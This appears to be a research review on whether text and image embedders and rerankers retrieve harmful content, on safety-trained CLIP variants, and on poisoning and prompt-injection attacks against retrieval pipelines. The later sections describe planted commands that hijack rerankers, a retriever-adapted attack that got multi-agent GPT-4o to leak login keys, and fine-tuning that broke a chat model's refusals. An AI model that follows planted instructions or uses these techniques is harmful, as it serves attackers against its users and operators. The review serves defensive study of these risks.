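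Skill at ordinary search explains much of the pattern. Across the six retrievers, top-5 accuracy on harmful requests has a correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on Natural Questions and 0.83 with accuracy on TriviaQA, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Six retrievers are too few for a precise estimate, and there are exceptions. Contriever did no better than DPR on Natural Questions but found more than twice as many of the harmful passages. BGE-en-icl was the best on both ordinary question sets but not on the harmful one.

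The Qwen-3 embedders allow a cleaner comparison, because BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues built them the same way except for size. Top-5 accuracy on the harmful requests rose with each increase in size, from 31.5% at 0.6 billion parameters to 46.7%, 50.8% and 54.2% at 8 billion. The average score on ordinary retrieval tasks also rose across the three larger sizes, from 34.9 to 42.7. These embedders are weaker at ordinary search than versions trained with relevance labels, so their lower scores on harmful requests don't mean retrievers have become safer since 2025.

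On this evidence, the retrievers were good at search and had no safety behavior. Builders who counted on the embedder to inherit safety from the model it was built from will need another safeguard, but the finding gives little cause for alarm to those who treat the embedder as an index and have safeguards elsewhere. If nothing else changes, the problem is likely to grow as developers compete to improve search.

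The follow-up, which used the same requests and passages, is the closest to a replication. Nobody appears to have published this test for the leading commercial embedders of 2026 or for any reranker. Rerankers would be especially interesting to test because they process the request and the passage together.

### Detailed requests and finished answers

Some newer retrievers accept instructions about what should count as a match, which lets a user ask for a particular kind of harmful document. To test this, BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy had a language model write ten different passages for each of 50 harmful requests, then a detailed query describing each passage. A query might, for example, ask for instructions that use only certain materials. They added the 500 passages to the collection and ran the queries through Promptriever.

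The passage that matched the detailed query had an average rank of 2.09, on a scale from 0 (the top result) to 100. About two other passages typically ranked above it, although the collection held nine more on the same request, so the retriever was evidently sensitive to the details. But the language model had written each query from the passage it was meant to find, and a real user would rarely know a document's features so exactly. The researchers also ran this test only on Promptriever, so it doesn't show how much of the precision came from following instructions. An ordinary retriever given the same long queries might have done nearly as well.

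The researchers then used a retriever, NV-Embed, to select up to ten passages for each of the 520 requests, and gave them to Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B to write answers. All three gave more harmful answers with passages than without. When Llama-3-8B received ten passages, a guard model flagged 67.12% of its answers.

The 67.12% rate doesn't show how often an assistant with normal instructions would comply, because the prompt told the generators always to fulfill the request and banned the usual refusal phrases, along with words such as "sorry" and "legal". In An and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, which used different questions and a different prompt, the same model's rate with unsafe documents was less than half as high.

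Nawal and colleagues tested their eight open models with a safety prompt that told them to avoid harmful content. Fetching a web page still raised the share of answers scoring at least 3 on the five-point harm scale from 28.7% to 47.1%.

### How artificial was the collection?

The researchers used machine-written harmful documents because real ones are hard to collect. They list this as one of the study's limitations, since retrievers may favor machine-written text. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) have since tested 13 retrievers for this preference, using 14 datasets that pair human-written passages with machine-written versions of the same content. Their score is the share of the top five places held by human-written passages minus the share held by machine-written ones, with higher places counting more.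 A score of 1 means all five passages are human-written, and −1 means all five are machine-written.

Retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favored machine-written text in nearly every case, while general-purpose embedders varied. Fine-tuning Contriever on MS MARCO, a large set of labeled web searches, lowered its score on that dataset from +0.280 to +0.012. Huang and colleagues attribute the shift to the labels, because passages marked as relevant, like machine-written text, tend to be more fluent and use more specific words. The Contriever in the study of harmful requests had also been fine-tuned on MS MARCO.

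The preference could therefore have helped the harmful passages outrank Wikipedia. It explains less of the headline accuracy. The four newer retrievers almost always ranked a machine-written passage first, and a general preference for machine-written text wouldn't help a retriever choose the right one among 1,796. Huang and colleagues did not test those four, so the size of any effect on them is unknown.

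The wording of the passages may matter more. The model wrote each passage in reply to the request, and the passages often repeat the request's wording. One request is "Anonymous Cyberbullying App", and the passage written for it has the same title. A real page on such a subject would seldom match a request so closely, so searching real pages is probably harder than this test.

Another simplification, counting every Wikipedia passage as harmless, works in the opposite direction. Indira Saravanan and Fraser built a set of harmful questions from facts in Wikipedia articles.

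### What does a search engine already provide?

The collection contained an answer to every harmful request, so the results show what happens when dangerous material is available to retrieve. They have little bearing on a housing association whose files contain none. The study also did not measure how much extra help a retriever gives someone who already has a search engine.

Nawal and colleagues tested search on the open web using 320 requests from HarmBench, another standard set. A language model looked for matching pages through a service that combines Google, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, and could revise its query up to ten times per request. GPT-4 then rated how fully each page supplied what the request had asked for. The search found at least one page with the top rating for 296 of the 320 requests (92.5%).

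The rating reflects whether a page seems to answer the request, but nobody tested whether the instructions work. Some of the requests were for copyrighted text, which is a different kind of harm. The search was also persistent, so although the pages exist, a casual user might not find them right away. Even so, if an embedder in a web-search assistant withheld such pages, a determined user could usually find one elsewhere.

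That weakens the case for putting refusals into embedders that search the public web, but doesn't settle the question. A better retriever may save a user time or make up for a lack of expertise, and a generator that turns five scattered pages into one clear answer may save much more time. To measure this, researchers would need to give people the same task with an ordinary search engine and with the newer system, then compare what they obtained and how long it took. The studies of harmful retrieval described here only compare models with one another.

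Private collections are different because public search engines don't cover them. If a laboratory's internal records or a landlord's tenant files contain something dangerous, the retriever may be the only practical way for an outsider to find it. BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy didn't test retrieval of personal information, but they warn that the same retrievers could find home addresses and other private details in large collections. The detailed queries that worked so well for harmful instructions would also suit searches for personal information.

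## Can an embedding model be trained to be safe?

BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy found that an embedder doesn't reliably inherit refusals from the chat model it was built from, but some researchers have tried to train safety into the embedder directly. Nearly all of that work uses models that embed both images and text. The best known of these models is CLIP, which has one encoder for text and another for images. It is trained to place a picture and its caption close together in a shared space, so a user can search for photographs with a description or for captions with a photograph. Because CLIP's encoders are also used in other systems, including the image generator Stable Diffusion and LLaVA, an assistant that describes pictures, a safer CLIP could improve several products at once.

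### How Safe-CLIP redirects harmful inputs

CLIP learned from captioned images from the web, some of them violent or pornographic. In *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) tried to train the model to give a harmful sentence the vector that the original CLIP gives a cleaned-up version of it, and to do the same for images.

The first step was to build matched safe and unsafe examples from 165,000 ordinary photographs with captions. A language model rewrote each caption to add something from one of 20 categories, such as hate, violence, nudity, drug use or weapons, and an image generator drew the new scene. Each example had a safe caption t, a safe image v, an unsafe caption t\* and an unsafe image v\*.

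The researchers kept a frozen copy of CLIP's text and image encoders, T₀ and V₀, as a fixed reference. They trained the working encoders, T and V, to reduce four quantities, or losses. Two of these redirect unsafe inputs. The simpler one, averaged over the examples, is

−[cos(T(t\*), T₀(t)) + cos(V(v\*), V₀(v))]

It falls as the unsafe caption's new vector approaches the safe caption's original one, and as the unsafe image approaches the safe image. The other redirection loss works across the two media, pulling an unsafe caption toward its safe image and away from the other images in the same training batch. The remaining two losses preserve what CLIP already does well. One is

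−[cos(T(t), T₀(t)) + cos(V(v), V₀(v))]

which penalizes any movement of the safe inputs. The other keeps safe captions matched to their images.

The table shows how often the search found the right item. The collection held both safe and unsafe items, and the right item for an unsafe query was its safe counterpart.

| Query | Collection | Measure | CLIP | Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe caption | Safe images | First place | 36.8% | 45.9% |
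| Safe image | Safe captions | First place | 39.8% | 45.3% |
| Unsafe caption | Safe and unsafe images | First place | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Unsafe caption | Safe and unsafe images | First ten | 24.8% | 46.9% |
| Unsafe image | Safe and unsafe captions | First place | 4.5% | 19.1% |
| Unsafe image | Safe and unsafe captions | First ten | 32.9% | 62.9% |

The improvement on safe queries probably comes from extra training on this kind of caption, since a version trained without the redirection losses scored slightly higher still when searching captions (48.1%).

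The researchers also mixed real unsafe photographs with 10,000 ordinary web images. In a collection of nudity, unsafe captions retrieved an unsafe image first 57.1% of the time with CLIP and 8.4% with Safe-CLIP. In a collection covering subjects such as harm and discrimination, the rate fell from 47.8% to 16.7%. A CLIP-style model trained on cleaned data did little better than CLIP on the first collection and worse on the second, so cleaning the data was less effective here than redirection.

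Redirection can still return harmful documents, and it can worsen the ranking for harmless queries. In the toy lock collection, suppose training moves the would-be burglar's question from (3, 4) to the tenant's vector, (1, 0). The maintenance guide now ranks first with 0.80, but the burglar's guide still scores 0.60, so with k = 2 the retriever returns both. Suppose training also moves the burglar's guide onto the maintenance guide's vector, (4, 3), as Safe-CLIP tries to do with unsafe images. Both guides then score 0.80 for everybody, including the tenant, for whom the maintenance guide used to rank clearly first.

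Something similar may explain why Safe-CLIP often had the right safe image in its first ten results but seldom in first place. The main retrieval tests of Safe-CLIP and its successors pair harmless queries with harmless collections and harmful queries with mixed ones. They don't measure how often a harmless query brings up a harmful picture, so it's unclear how much harm this problem could do.

### The cost to ordinary performance

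CLIP can also sort pictures into categories it was never specifically trained on, by comparing each picture's vector with those of the category names. This zero-shot classification is a fair test of how much general knowledge survives retraining. *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) measured it on 11 datasets, where CLIP averaged 74.3% and Safe-CLIP 52.2%.

They blame the fixed pairs for much of the loss. In one training example, a caption about a gun on a table next to a child was paired with a safe caption about a cake on a table next to fruit. Training pulled the gun caption toward the cake caption and pushed it away from better matches in the same batch, such as one about a child sitting at a table with some food.

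SafeR-CLIP makes three changes. For each unsafe caption, it first looks through all the safe captions and picks the one that the original CLIP places closest. Call that caption t′. It then replaces the redirection loss that worked across the two media. For an unsafe image the new loss is

log(1 + e^(cos(V(v\*), T₀(t\*)) − cos(V(v\*), T₀(t′))))

The loss falls as the image moves away from its own unsafe caption and toward the nearest safe one, and it no longer pushes the image away from other safe captions. Training starts with the pairs that are already most alike and adds harder ones later.

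The average rose to 60.2%, which is the reported 8.0-point recovery but still 14.1 points below CLIP. A version of CLIP trained only on the safe examples, without redirection, scored 67.3%, so about 7 points of the loss seem to come from retraining on this narrow set of captions. If so, redirection itself lowered Safe-CLIP's average by about 15 points and SafeR-CLIP's by about 7.

Safety also improved. When the researchers ran the Safe-CLIP test set themselves, their model retrieved the matching safe image for an unsafe caption 27.9% of the time, compared with 14.5% for Safe-CLIP. On a new set of 1,000 more closely matched examples, the rates were 79.5% and 35.4%.

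### Separating harmful content instead of erasing it

Both methods try to make the model ignore harm. Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models*, tried to make it keep track of harm instead. Their model, HySAC, uses hyperbolic space, a curved geometry in which the available room grows very fast with distance from a central point. It suits hierarchies, because a few general ideas can sit near the center with many specific ones further out. HySAC treats an unsafe scene as a more specific version of a safe one, and its training aims for this order of distances from the center:

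safe text < safe image < unsafe text < unsafe image

The distance then works as a rough danger reading, and software can use it to change a search. If r is the center and q the query, the software replaces the query with

q′ = r + τ × (q − r) / ‖q − r‖

where τ is a distance typical of the wanted kind of content. The query keeps its direction, which mostly carries the subject, and moves inward to where safe items lie.

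With this adjustment, HySAC ranked the corresponding safe image first for 30.5% of unsafe captions, compared with 8.0% for Safe-CLIP. HySAC also kept harmful items distinct from one another. In a collection of only unsafe images, it matched unsafe captions to their own images 81.4% of the time, compared with 73.1% for CLIP and 58.0% for Safe-CLIP. HySAC's lead over CLIP may be due to its training on examples of this kind, which CLIP lacked. Safe-CLIP's drop is harder to explain, since it was trained on them too.

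HySAC has a dual-use drawback, because moving the query outward instead of inward makes it better at finding harmful pictures. The researchers tested this as a feature for moderators but planned to release the software without it, and they point out that anybody can misuse ordinary CLIP as well. Leaving the feature out is a modest barrier to someone who has the model and the published formula. In a hosted service, users have no direct access to the model, so the operator can decide who may move queries in each direction.

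### Four safe encoders compared

The newest of these models is *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026). The team noticed that earlier training data counted every machine-made example as unsafe, even though a caption about fraud may produce a picture of an ordinary office. In their new dataset, 47.7% of the machine-made pairs had a harmless caption, a harmless image or both. They labeled captions and images separately, and trained the model to redirect only the unsafe ones and leave the others where CLIP had put them.

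They then compared the models by how often a harmful query returned a harmful item as the top result. The table shows results for the Safe-CLIP test set and two of the collections of real photographs.

| Model | Caption query: test set | Nudity | Broader harms | Image query: test set | Nudity | Broader harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 90.9% | 57.1% | 47.8% | 90.5% | 65.6% | 41.4% |
| Safe-CLIP | 51.4% | 8.2% | 16.4% | 57.7% | 28.8% | 34.5% |
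| HySAC | 18.7% | 3.8% | 19.9% | 74.9% | 15.6% | 2.1% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 37.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.7% | 70.3% | 52.7% |
| ShieldCLIP | 14.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 22.6% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

ShieldCLIP does best overall, and its accuracy on six zero-shot classification sets averages 78.6%, close to CLIP's 80.2%. The SafeR-CLIP row needs caution because its figures for image queries on the real photographs are 70.3% and 52.7%, while Yousaf and colleagues had reported 10.7% and 3.1%. The two teams' figures for unmodified CLIP also differ widely (65.6% and 94.1% for image queries on nudity), so their tests can't have been the same. Each team found its own model to be the best, so an independent comparison would be more useful than either team's.

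A rate near zero for one type of query can also be misleading. When Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues trained a version with cosine losses alone, harmful captions never retrieved a harmful image as the top result, but harmful images always retrieved a harmful caption. In the successful versions, giving more weight to redirection lowered the rate for caption queries on the researchers' own test set from 18.9% to 1.5%, but images that Stable Diffusion produced with the encoder matched their prompts less well. The researchers chose a setting in between, with a rate of 3.5%.

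The best evidence for putting safety in an encoder comes from the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. With ShieldCLIP as its text encoder, it produced harmful images for 3.5% of a standard set of risky prompts, down from 38.1%. On three sets of prompts that other researchers had written to get past safety measures, the rate was 1.3% or less. None of those prompts were written to target ShieldCLIP, so they don't show how well it would work against an attacker who had studied it.

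### The nearest work on text

Nobody appears to have published a text embedder trained to refuse harmful requests. Training embedders to represent a chat model's likely reply had only a modest effect. Three other lines of work on text come close to training an embedder this way.

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, used an embedder to offset the bias of a whole pipeline. They asked questions with many correct answers, such as naming a famous athlete, and scored the answers from −1 (always a man) to 1 (always a woman). The pipeline's bias R followed a simple line:

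R = s × E + L + ε

E is the bias of the documents the embedder picks, L is the language model's own bias without documents, s measures how strongly the model follows what it reads, and ε covers everything else. To bring R to zero, the embedder needs a bias of

E = −(L + ε) / s

All six language models favored men, so an embedder had to favor women, not just be neutral, to balance them. The researchers fine-tuned small embedders of 109 million parameters to do this, and one balanced a Llama model of 405 billion parameters with almost no loss in search quality.

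The formula also shows the method's limits. If L is −0.8, s is 0.5 and ε is zero, the embedder would need a bias of 1.6, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 1. The right embedder also depends on the generator. In a similar test of political leaning, the best embedder bias was 0.53 with Mistral 7B and 0.04 with the large Llama. A supplier can't know which generator a buyer will use, so it can't set the right bias in advance. The method also assumes that a better document exists. It can choose between a page on a male athlete and one on a female athlete, but it can't help when every good match is harmful.

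Removing particular items is a more direct approach. *Neural Machine Unranking* (2024) defines the task of making a trained ranking model forget chosen queries or documents. Hou, Finke and Cosma (2024), in *Neural Corrective Machine Unranking*, add a substitute for each forgotten document. Without a substitute, a gap in the results might lead users to suspect a deletion and look harder for what is missing, and moving the next document up might put something misleading first. Their method trains the model to score the unwanted document as low as irrelevant ones and to give the substitute roughly the score the unwanted document had. They tested it on four ranking models and report that it outperformed seven alternatives at both forgetting and correction.

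Unranking works only for pairs of queries and documents that somebody has listed. An owner who can list a burglar's guide can usually delete it from the collection, which is simpler and more certain. Unranking makes more sense when the document must stay available for other queries, or when the owner can change the ranking model but not the collection.

The third approach lets a reranker return nothing. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Faysse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy Reranking*, compute a confidence value from the scores of the candidate documents, sorted from lowest to highest:

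c = β₀ + β₁s₁ + … + β_k s_k

They fit the weights β on questions with known answers, so that c predicts how good the ranking is. If c falls below a threshold, the system abstains. They tested the method on 22 models and six datasets in three languages, with ten candidates per query. The fitted formula beat simpler rules, such as using the top score alone. It works without access to the model's internals and adds almost no delay.

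Like a minimum score, the formula measures only how well the search went, so the system would be least likely to abstain when a harmful question has a close match, even though its abstentions look like refusals from the outside.

### The same words from different people

An embedder computes a vector from the text alone, so a locksmith and a burglar who type the same question get the same results, however good the model's training. The wording often doesn't reveal the user's purpose. The image work largely avoids this problem because it treats the content itself as unsafe, whoever asks. That suits a picture search for children much better than a hospital, a newspaper archive or a police department, since the 20 original categories include blood, suffering and weapons.

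Broader definitions bring more doubtful cases. ShieldCLIP extends the list to 28 categories, including mental health issues. The source list of 578 harmful concepts includes "LGBTQ+ individuals" and homophobia in a group the researchers named "discrimination". Labeling each caption separately should leave harmless text on these subjects in place. But when people checked 1,000 of the machine-made pairs, they agreed with the automatic label for 86% of the captions and 81% of the images. Training builds some of the labeling mistakes into the vectors, and a user who gets poor results about depression cannot see the cause. A guard model also makes mistakes, but its owner can log each decision and reverse it.

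Supporters of safe embedders can reply that some content is dangerous or illegal in anyone's hands, so withholding it requires no knowledge of the user. That is a good argument for withholding a narrow list of items, but the owner could also remove those items from the collection before anyone searches it.

### Who needs accurate vectors for harmful content?

Moderators look for copies of a violent video, researchers group extremist posts by theme, and developers train safety classifiers on embeddings. All of them need vectors that represent harmful content accurately. Safety training could make embeddings less useful for this work, as Safe-CLIP's drop from 73.1% to 58.0% in matching unsafe captions to their images suggests.

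The loss can affect ordinary users too. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues show a photograph of a sink full of red liquid. With the original CLIP encoder, LLaVA described what appeared to be blood and suggested that someone had been injured. With either Safe-CLIP or ShieldCLIP, it described a sink filled with water. The researchers present this as a success because the description is no longer disturbing. For a blind user who wants to know what is in the room, the description is a dangerous error, and unlike a refusal, it gives no sign that something is missing.

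HySAC addresses part of this objection by keeping the information and changing only the search. Another option is to run two embedders, a faithful one for moderators and a safe one for the public, but this requires storing and maintaining two sets of vectors.

### Replacing the model and rebuilding the index

Safety training in an open model protects only the systems whose operators choose to keep it. The original CLIP is still available, and retraining can quickly undo safety training. Poppi, Poppi and colleagues produced their harmful captions by fine-tuning Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, and found that 100 example pairs were enough to break its refusals. They withheld the unsafe images from their dataset and offered the text only to verified researchers. Nobody seems to have tested how easily ShieldCLIP would lose its safety training. This limitation matters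 little for a hosted product, because the user who sends the harmful query can't replace the embedder.

A builder who wants a safe embedder usually has to re-embed the whole collection, because vectors from different models aren't comparable. The preservation losses are meant to reduce this problem by keeping safe inputs close to their original CLIP vectors, and Safe-CLIP's training matches unsafe captions directly to image vectors from the frozen encoder. In principle, a builder could use the new encoder for queries and keep the stored image vectors, which would also avoid moving harmful images closer to harmless ones. None of the papers on these encoders measures how well that works or how much work re-indexing would take. HySAC doesn't allow this approach, because it needs new vectors and a different measure of distance. Yousaf and colleagues describe hyperbolic models as incompatible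 with today's downstream applications for this reason.

### A risk score beside an unchanged embedding

A builder can avoid most of these objections by leaving the embedder unchanged and storing a separate risk score with each item, which estimates how harmful it is. The search still ranks items by similarity, and a separate rule uses the risk score to withhold an item, rank it lower or show it only to moderators. The owner can change this rule for one group of users without retraining anything. Researchers have proposed using a similar pair of scores to choose an agent's tools.

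Such a score can take little computation. Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues tested a classifier made of CLIP's unchanged image encoder and one added layer. It recognized 97.3% of 1,000 nude images, compared with 99.5% for HySAC. The added layer takes the finished vector as input, so a builder could run it over the vectors already in the index. The classifier works only because ordinary CLIP still represents nudity accurately, so training an embedder to ignore harm would probably weaken a classifier that depends on it.

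HySAC's small lead also depended on where the researchers set the threshold. The threshold that caught 99.5% of the nude images wrongly flagged 43.7% of the safe pictures in a second, mixed set. A slightly higher threshold cut the false alarms to 16.5% but caught only 89.2% of the nude images. The accuracy figures for the mixed set are inconsistent with the error rates printed beside them, so the exact numbers are doubtful, but the trade-off between catching nude images and wrongly flagging safe ones is clear enough.

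Another limit of a stored score, shared by the safe embedders, is that it describes the item and not the request. The guard model in the web page experiment did much better when it also had the request. A builder could use the stored score to pick out the doubtful items and send only those, with the user's question, to a slower model that reads both.

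## Do retrieval and reranking stop planted text or help it?

A risk score for violence or nudity would miss a page of false advice about door locks, because nothing on the page looks dangerous. The retriever and the reranker can each drop the page or move it up the list, which partly determines whether the page does any harm.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) divides the attacker's task into two conditions. The retrieval condition holds if the planted text is among the k items the retriever returns for the target question. The generation condition holds if the language model, given that text alone, produces the answer the attacker wants. The two can conflict. A page that merely repeats the tenant's question would match it almost perfectly but give the language model nothing false to pass on.

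The attacker in this study could not read the collection or query the language model, and could only add five texts for each targeted question. In a collection of almost 2.7 million texts, that was enough to produce the attacker's answer to 97% of the targeted questions from one standard set. The models are now old and the basic pipeline had no reranker. With a reranker in between, the chance of success has three factors:

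P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(passed on, if retrieved) × P(changes the answer, if passed on)

Researchers have often measured only the last factor, by handing the planted text straight to the generator.

### Seven attacks on a shopping assistant

Yin and colleagues measured all three. Their attacker is a seller who edits one product's description so that a shopping assistant will recommend it. They used Amazon product data, with 200 shopping queries for a keyword retriever and 200 for an embedder. Qwen3-8B was both the reranker and the generator, and as the generator it recommended three of the five products it received. An attack succeeded if the edited product was one of those three.

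The seven attacks came from earlier papers and differ in what the attacker needs. Instruction override adds a fixed command to the description and requires no access to any model. CORE-review, CORE-reason and TAP use a second language model to improve the added text, so the attacker has to see the target system's replies. SRP, RAF and STS are gradient-based, meaning the attacker calculates the added text from the target model's weights.

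The researchers first put the edited product tenth in a list of ten and gave the list directly to the generator, as earlier studies had done. They then added the reranker. Attack success rose by 16.5 percentage points on average when the generator still received all ten products. Cutting the list to five reduced that gain by 4.6 points.

The order of the list explains much of the increase. The generator was more likely to recommend an edited product that appeared early in its input, and the reranker moved edited products up. The reranker favored edited products that appeared late in its own input, so a low rank from the retriever did not hurt them at this stage. With instruction override, the reranker placed the edited product in its top three 31.2% of the time when the product was sixth in its input and 66.2% of the time when it was tenth.

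Finally, the researchers put the edited description back into the searchable collection, so the retriever had to find it again. The table covers products whose original descriptions ranked tenth after reranking, too low to reach the generator. The figures are averages for the two retrievers.

| Attack | Success with generator alone | Success with reranker added | Still retrieved after the edit | Success in full pipeline |
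|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | 11.0% | 43.5% | 59.3% | 14.8% |
| CORE-review | 30.2% | 55.0% | 92.3% | 46.8% |
| CORE-reason | 30.5% | 49.5% | 94.8% | 53.5% |
| TAP | 77.5% | 56.8% | 88.3% | 40.3% |
| SRP | 1.2% | 2.3% | 76.8% | 1.0% |
| RAF | 2.2% | 1.8% | 76.8% | 2.0% |
| STS | 1.0% | 1.3% | 71.3% | 0.8% |

On average, 79.9% of the edited products survived retrieval. The average success rate across the seven attacks was about 22% with the generator alone. Adding the reranker raised it to 30%, and adding the retriever to complete the pipeline lowered it to 23%.

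Individual attacks differed widely from that average. TAP became less successful at both stages. The reranker made instruction override about four times as successful, but the retriever then removed most of that gain. CORE-reason became more successful at both stages because its text stays close to the shopper's query, and the retriever ranks such text higher.

The gradient-based attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time in the full pipeline. Yin and colleagues describe this as a collapse, but in this setup the attacks rarely worked even when the generator received their text directly, so the other stages account for little of their failure.

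For instruction override with the embedder, the three factors are

0.680 × 0.375 × 0.686 ≈ 0.175

so the attack succeeded 17.5% of the time. The middle factor is the lowest. Of the edited products that the retriever still found, only 37.5% made the final five, although the figure was 73.5% when the researchers fixed the product in the reranker's list. Retrieval therefore seems to have weakened the attack in more ways than by dropping products, perhaps partly by changing the order in which the reranker saw them.

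Attacks succeeded more often for products that started closer to the top. When the clean product had ranked sixth, CORE-reason succeeded 69.5% of the time in the full pipeline, and instruction override succeeded 29% of the time. All these rates come from one small model, which the researchers chose partly because it was known to be vulnerable. They also left out customer ratings and sales history, which a seller can't easily fake and a real shop might use.

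### Why a command can hurt retrieval and help reranking

In the toy lock collection, suppose a planted page has the vector (4, 3) and so scores 0.80 for the tenant's question. Adding commands unrelated to locks might move its vector to (3, 4), which lowers its score to 0.60. The commands only make the page less about locks, because the embedder doesn't carry them out.

A language-model reranker receives the same commands in its prompt, next to the builder's instructions, and may follow them. Indirect prompt injection relies on the same weakness, but here it appears before the generator has read anything. The reranker can then move the page to the top of the results because of the same command that lowered its initial ranking.

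A document can still rank highly after unrelated text is added to it. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, inserted one unrelated sentence at the start of highly relevant passages. The altered passages still reached the top five 33% to 66% of the time with five embedders, and 42% to 74% of the time with four rerankers that score each passage separately. When they inserted two sentences, the ranges fell to 16–39% and 29–56%. The altered passages ranked first less than 10% of the time, but a pipeline that passes along the top five documents would include them at any of those five ranks.

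Rerankers that only score relevance can also rank text lower when it contains open commands. In one test from *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), researchers added a planted text to a reranker's 100 candidates. Purely relevant text reached the top five more than 99% of the time, but text with an openly added instruction did so only 62% to 70% of the time. When the researchers worked the same intent into informative prose, the rate was 85% to 91%. The rerankers penalized text because it strayed from the subject, not because they detected an attack.

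### Which rerankers follow planted instructions?

Besides listwise rerankers, there are pairwise ones, which pick the better of two documents, and setwise ones, which pick the best of a small group. *The Ranking Blind Spot* (Qian, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested all three by planting instructions in documents. Some instructions were meant to replace the ranking task with another, and others to change what counts as relevant. The paper reports success rates above 99% in many settings and concludes that stronger models were more vulnerable.

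A few months before their shopping experiment, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated these tests in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, correcting a faulty prompt in the listwise ones and adding more models. The table gives their results for instructions meant to change what counts as relevant. Each figure is the share of trials in which the reranker put the altered document first after not choosing the original version.

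| Model | Pairwise | Setwise | Listwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 3.0% | 5.3% | No valid rankings |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 83.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.4% | 96.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 91.6% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 71.0% | 90.5% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% |

Across all the tests, pairwise and setwise rerankers were the most vulnerable to planted instructions, and listwise ones were less so. A builder can't rely much on that difference for safety, because it disappears with the largest models and the lists held only four documents. Resistance to one kind of instruction also doesn't reliably predict resistance to another. Pairwise Qwen3-8B followed only 8.0% of the instructions in the table, but it followed 95.7% of those that tried to replace its task.

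Larger models were mostly more vulnerable, as Qian and colleagues had found. The pattern was fairly steady for Gemma-3 but irregular for Qwen3. In one pairwise test, attacks on the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, succeeded 99.9% of the time. The general trend is likely because these rerankers work by following instructions, so a more capable model may also be better at following an attacker's instructions.

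Flan-T5, an older model family, was the clear exception. Its two versions followed about 3% of planted instructions on average in the pairwise and setwise tests. The researchers suggest that its architecture helps, because its encoder processes the whole input in both directions before a separate decoder writes the output. They did not test this. Flan-T5 also differs from the others in its training, and it may follow instructions less readily in general.

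Flan-T5-XL resists planted instructions but is somewhat worse at ordinary search than the best model, Qwen3-14B. On clean documents, Flan-T5-XL scored 0.695 on nDCG@10 and Qwen3-14B scored 0.746. When the researchers planted instructions in every irrelevant candidate, Flan-T5-XL's score hardly changed. Llama-3.3-70B's score fell from 0.729 to an average of 0.144, far below the 0.506 that keyword search achieved without a reranker.

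Yin and colleagues acknowledge that this last test is unrealistic, since an attacker would have to know which candidates were irrelevant and edit them all. The high rates in the table also apply only after retrieval, when the altered document is already among the candidates. Neither study tested the leading models of 2026 as rerankers, and newer models may resist planted instructions better.

### An attacker who prepares for the retriever

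The retriever stopped four in ten instruction overrides in the shopping experiment, but the command was a standard text that nobody had adapted to the search. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) examines what happens when the attacker adapts the command to the search.

Tests covered 11 standard collections, with up to 8.8 million documents each. A planted command never reached the top five results for an ordinary question without preparation, but a single prepared item did so almost every time in most of the collections. In the two hardest collections, the rate for prepared items was typically above 80% and sometimes above 90%.

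The researchers also tried eight embedders, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba, and the rates were between 90% and 100%. Bigger and newer models were no safer. However, the tests on the 11 collections all used one small embedder, and the eight embedders all searched one collection of financial questions, so most combinations of embedder and collection were not tested.

An attacker needs only a target question, the ability to add one item to the collection, and access to the embedder through its ordinary paid service. They don't need to see the collection or the embedder's weights. Preparing an item for one question cost about $0.21 with the OpenAI and Voyage models. The attacker can buy access to the embedder directly from its supplier, so the pipeline's owner may notice nothing until the item arrives.

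A planted item p enters the top five for a question q when

s(q, p) > s(q, d₅)

where s is cosine similarity and d₅ is the fifth-best genuine document. In MS MARCO, one of the harder collections, the genuine document in fifth place had an average similarity of 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. Good competition therefore gives some protection. If the housing association has forty pages about locks, a planted one has to beat most of the best. If it has one page about an unusual boiler, almost any planted page on that boiler will get through.

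Keeping the choice of embedder secret also helps somewhat. Text the researchers prepared for one Qwen embedder usually worked on the other Qwen embedders but seldom on OpenAI's. Text prepared for OpenAI's model did better, averaging a 74% retrieval rate across the eight models. Rewording the user's question before the search lowered the rate by less than 10 points in most collections, and preparing the text for several wordings fully restored it.

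Getting past the retriever meets only the first of the two conditions. In a test with a real archive of company emails, the search found the planted message every time, but a single GPT-4o agent ran the attacker's code in no more than 4% of trials. When several GPT-4o agents shared the work, the rate reached 80% and the code sent out private login keys. Chang and colleagues suspect that the agent running the code trusted input from the other agents and never received the message the code came from.

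They did not test rerankers or searches that combine keywords with embeddings. Their results show that a retriever alone does little to stop planted text, but not whether later stages would catch what it lets through.

### How much protection remains?

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest to answering that in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*. They planted false answers rather than commands and tested six language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max. In a simple pipeline with a retriever and a generator, three earlier attacks, including a version of PoisonedRAG, succeeded 84% to 96% of the time. When the researchers split the documents into chunks, as most real systems do, and added a cross-encoder reranker, the success rate fell to between 12% and 37%.

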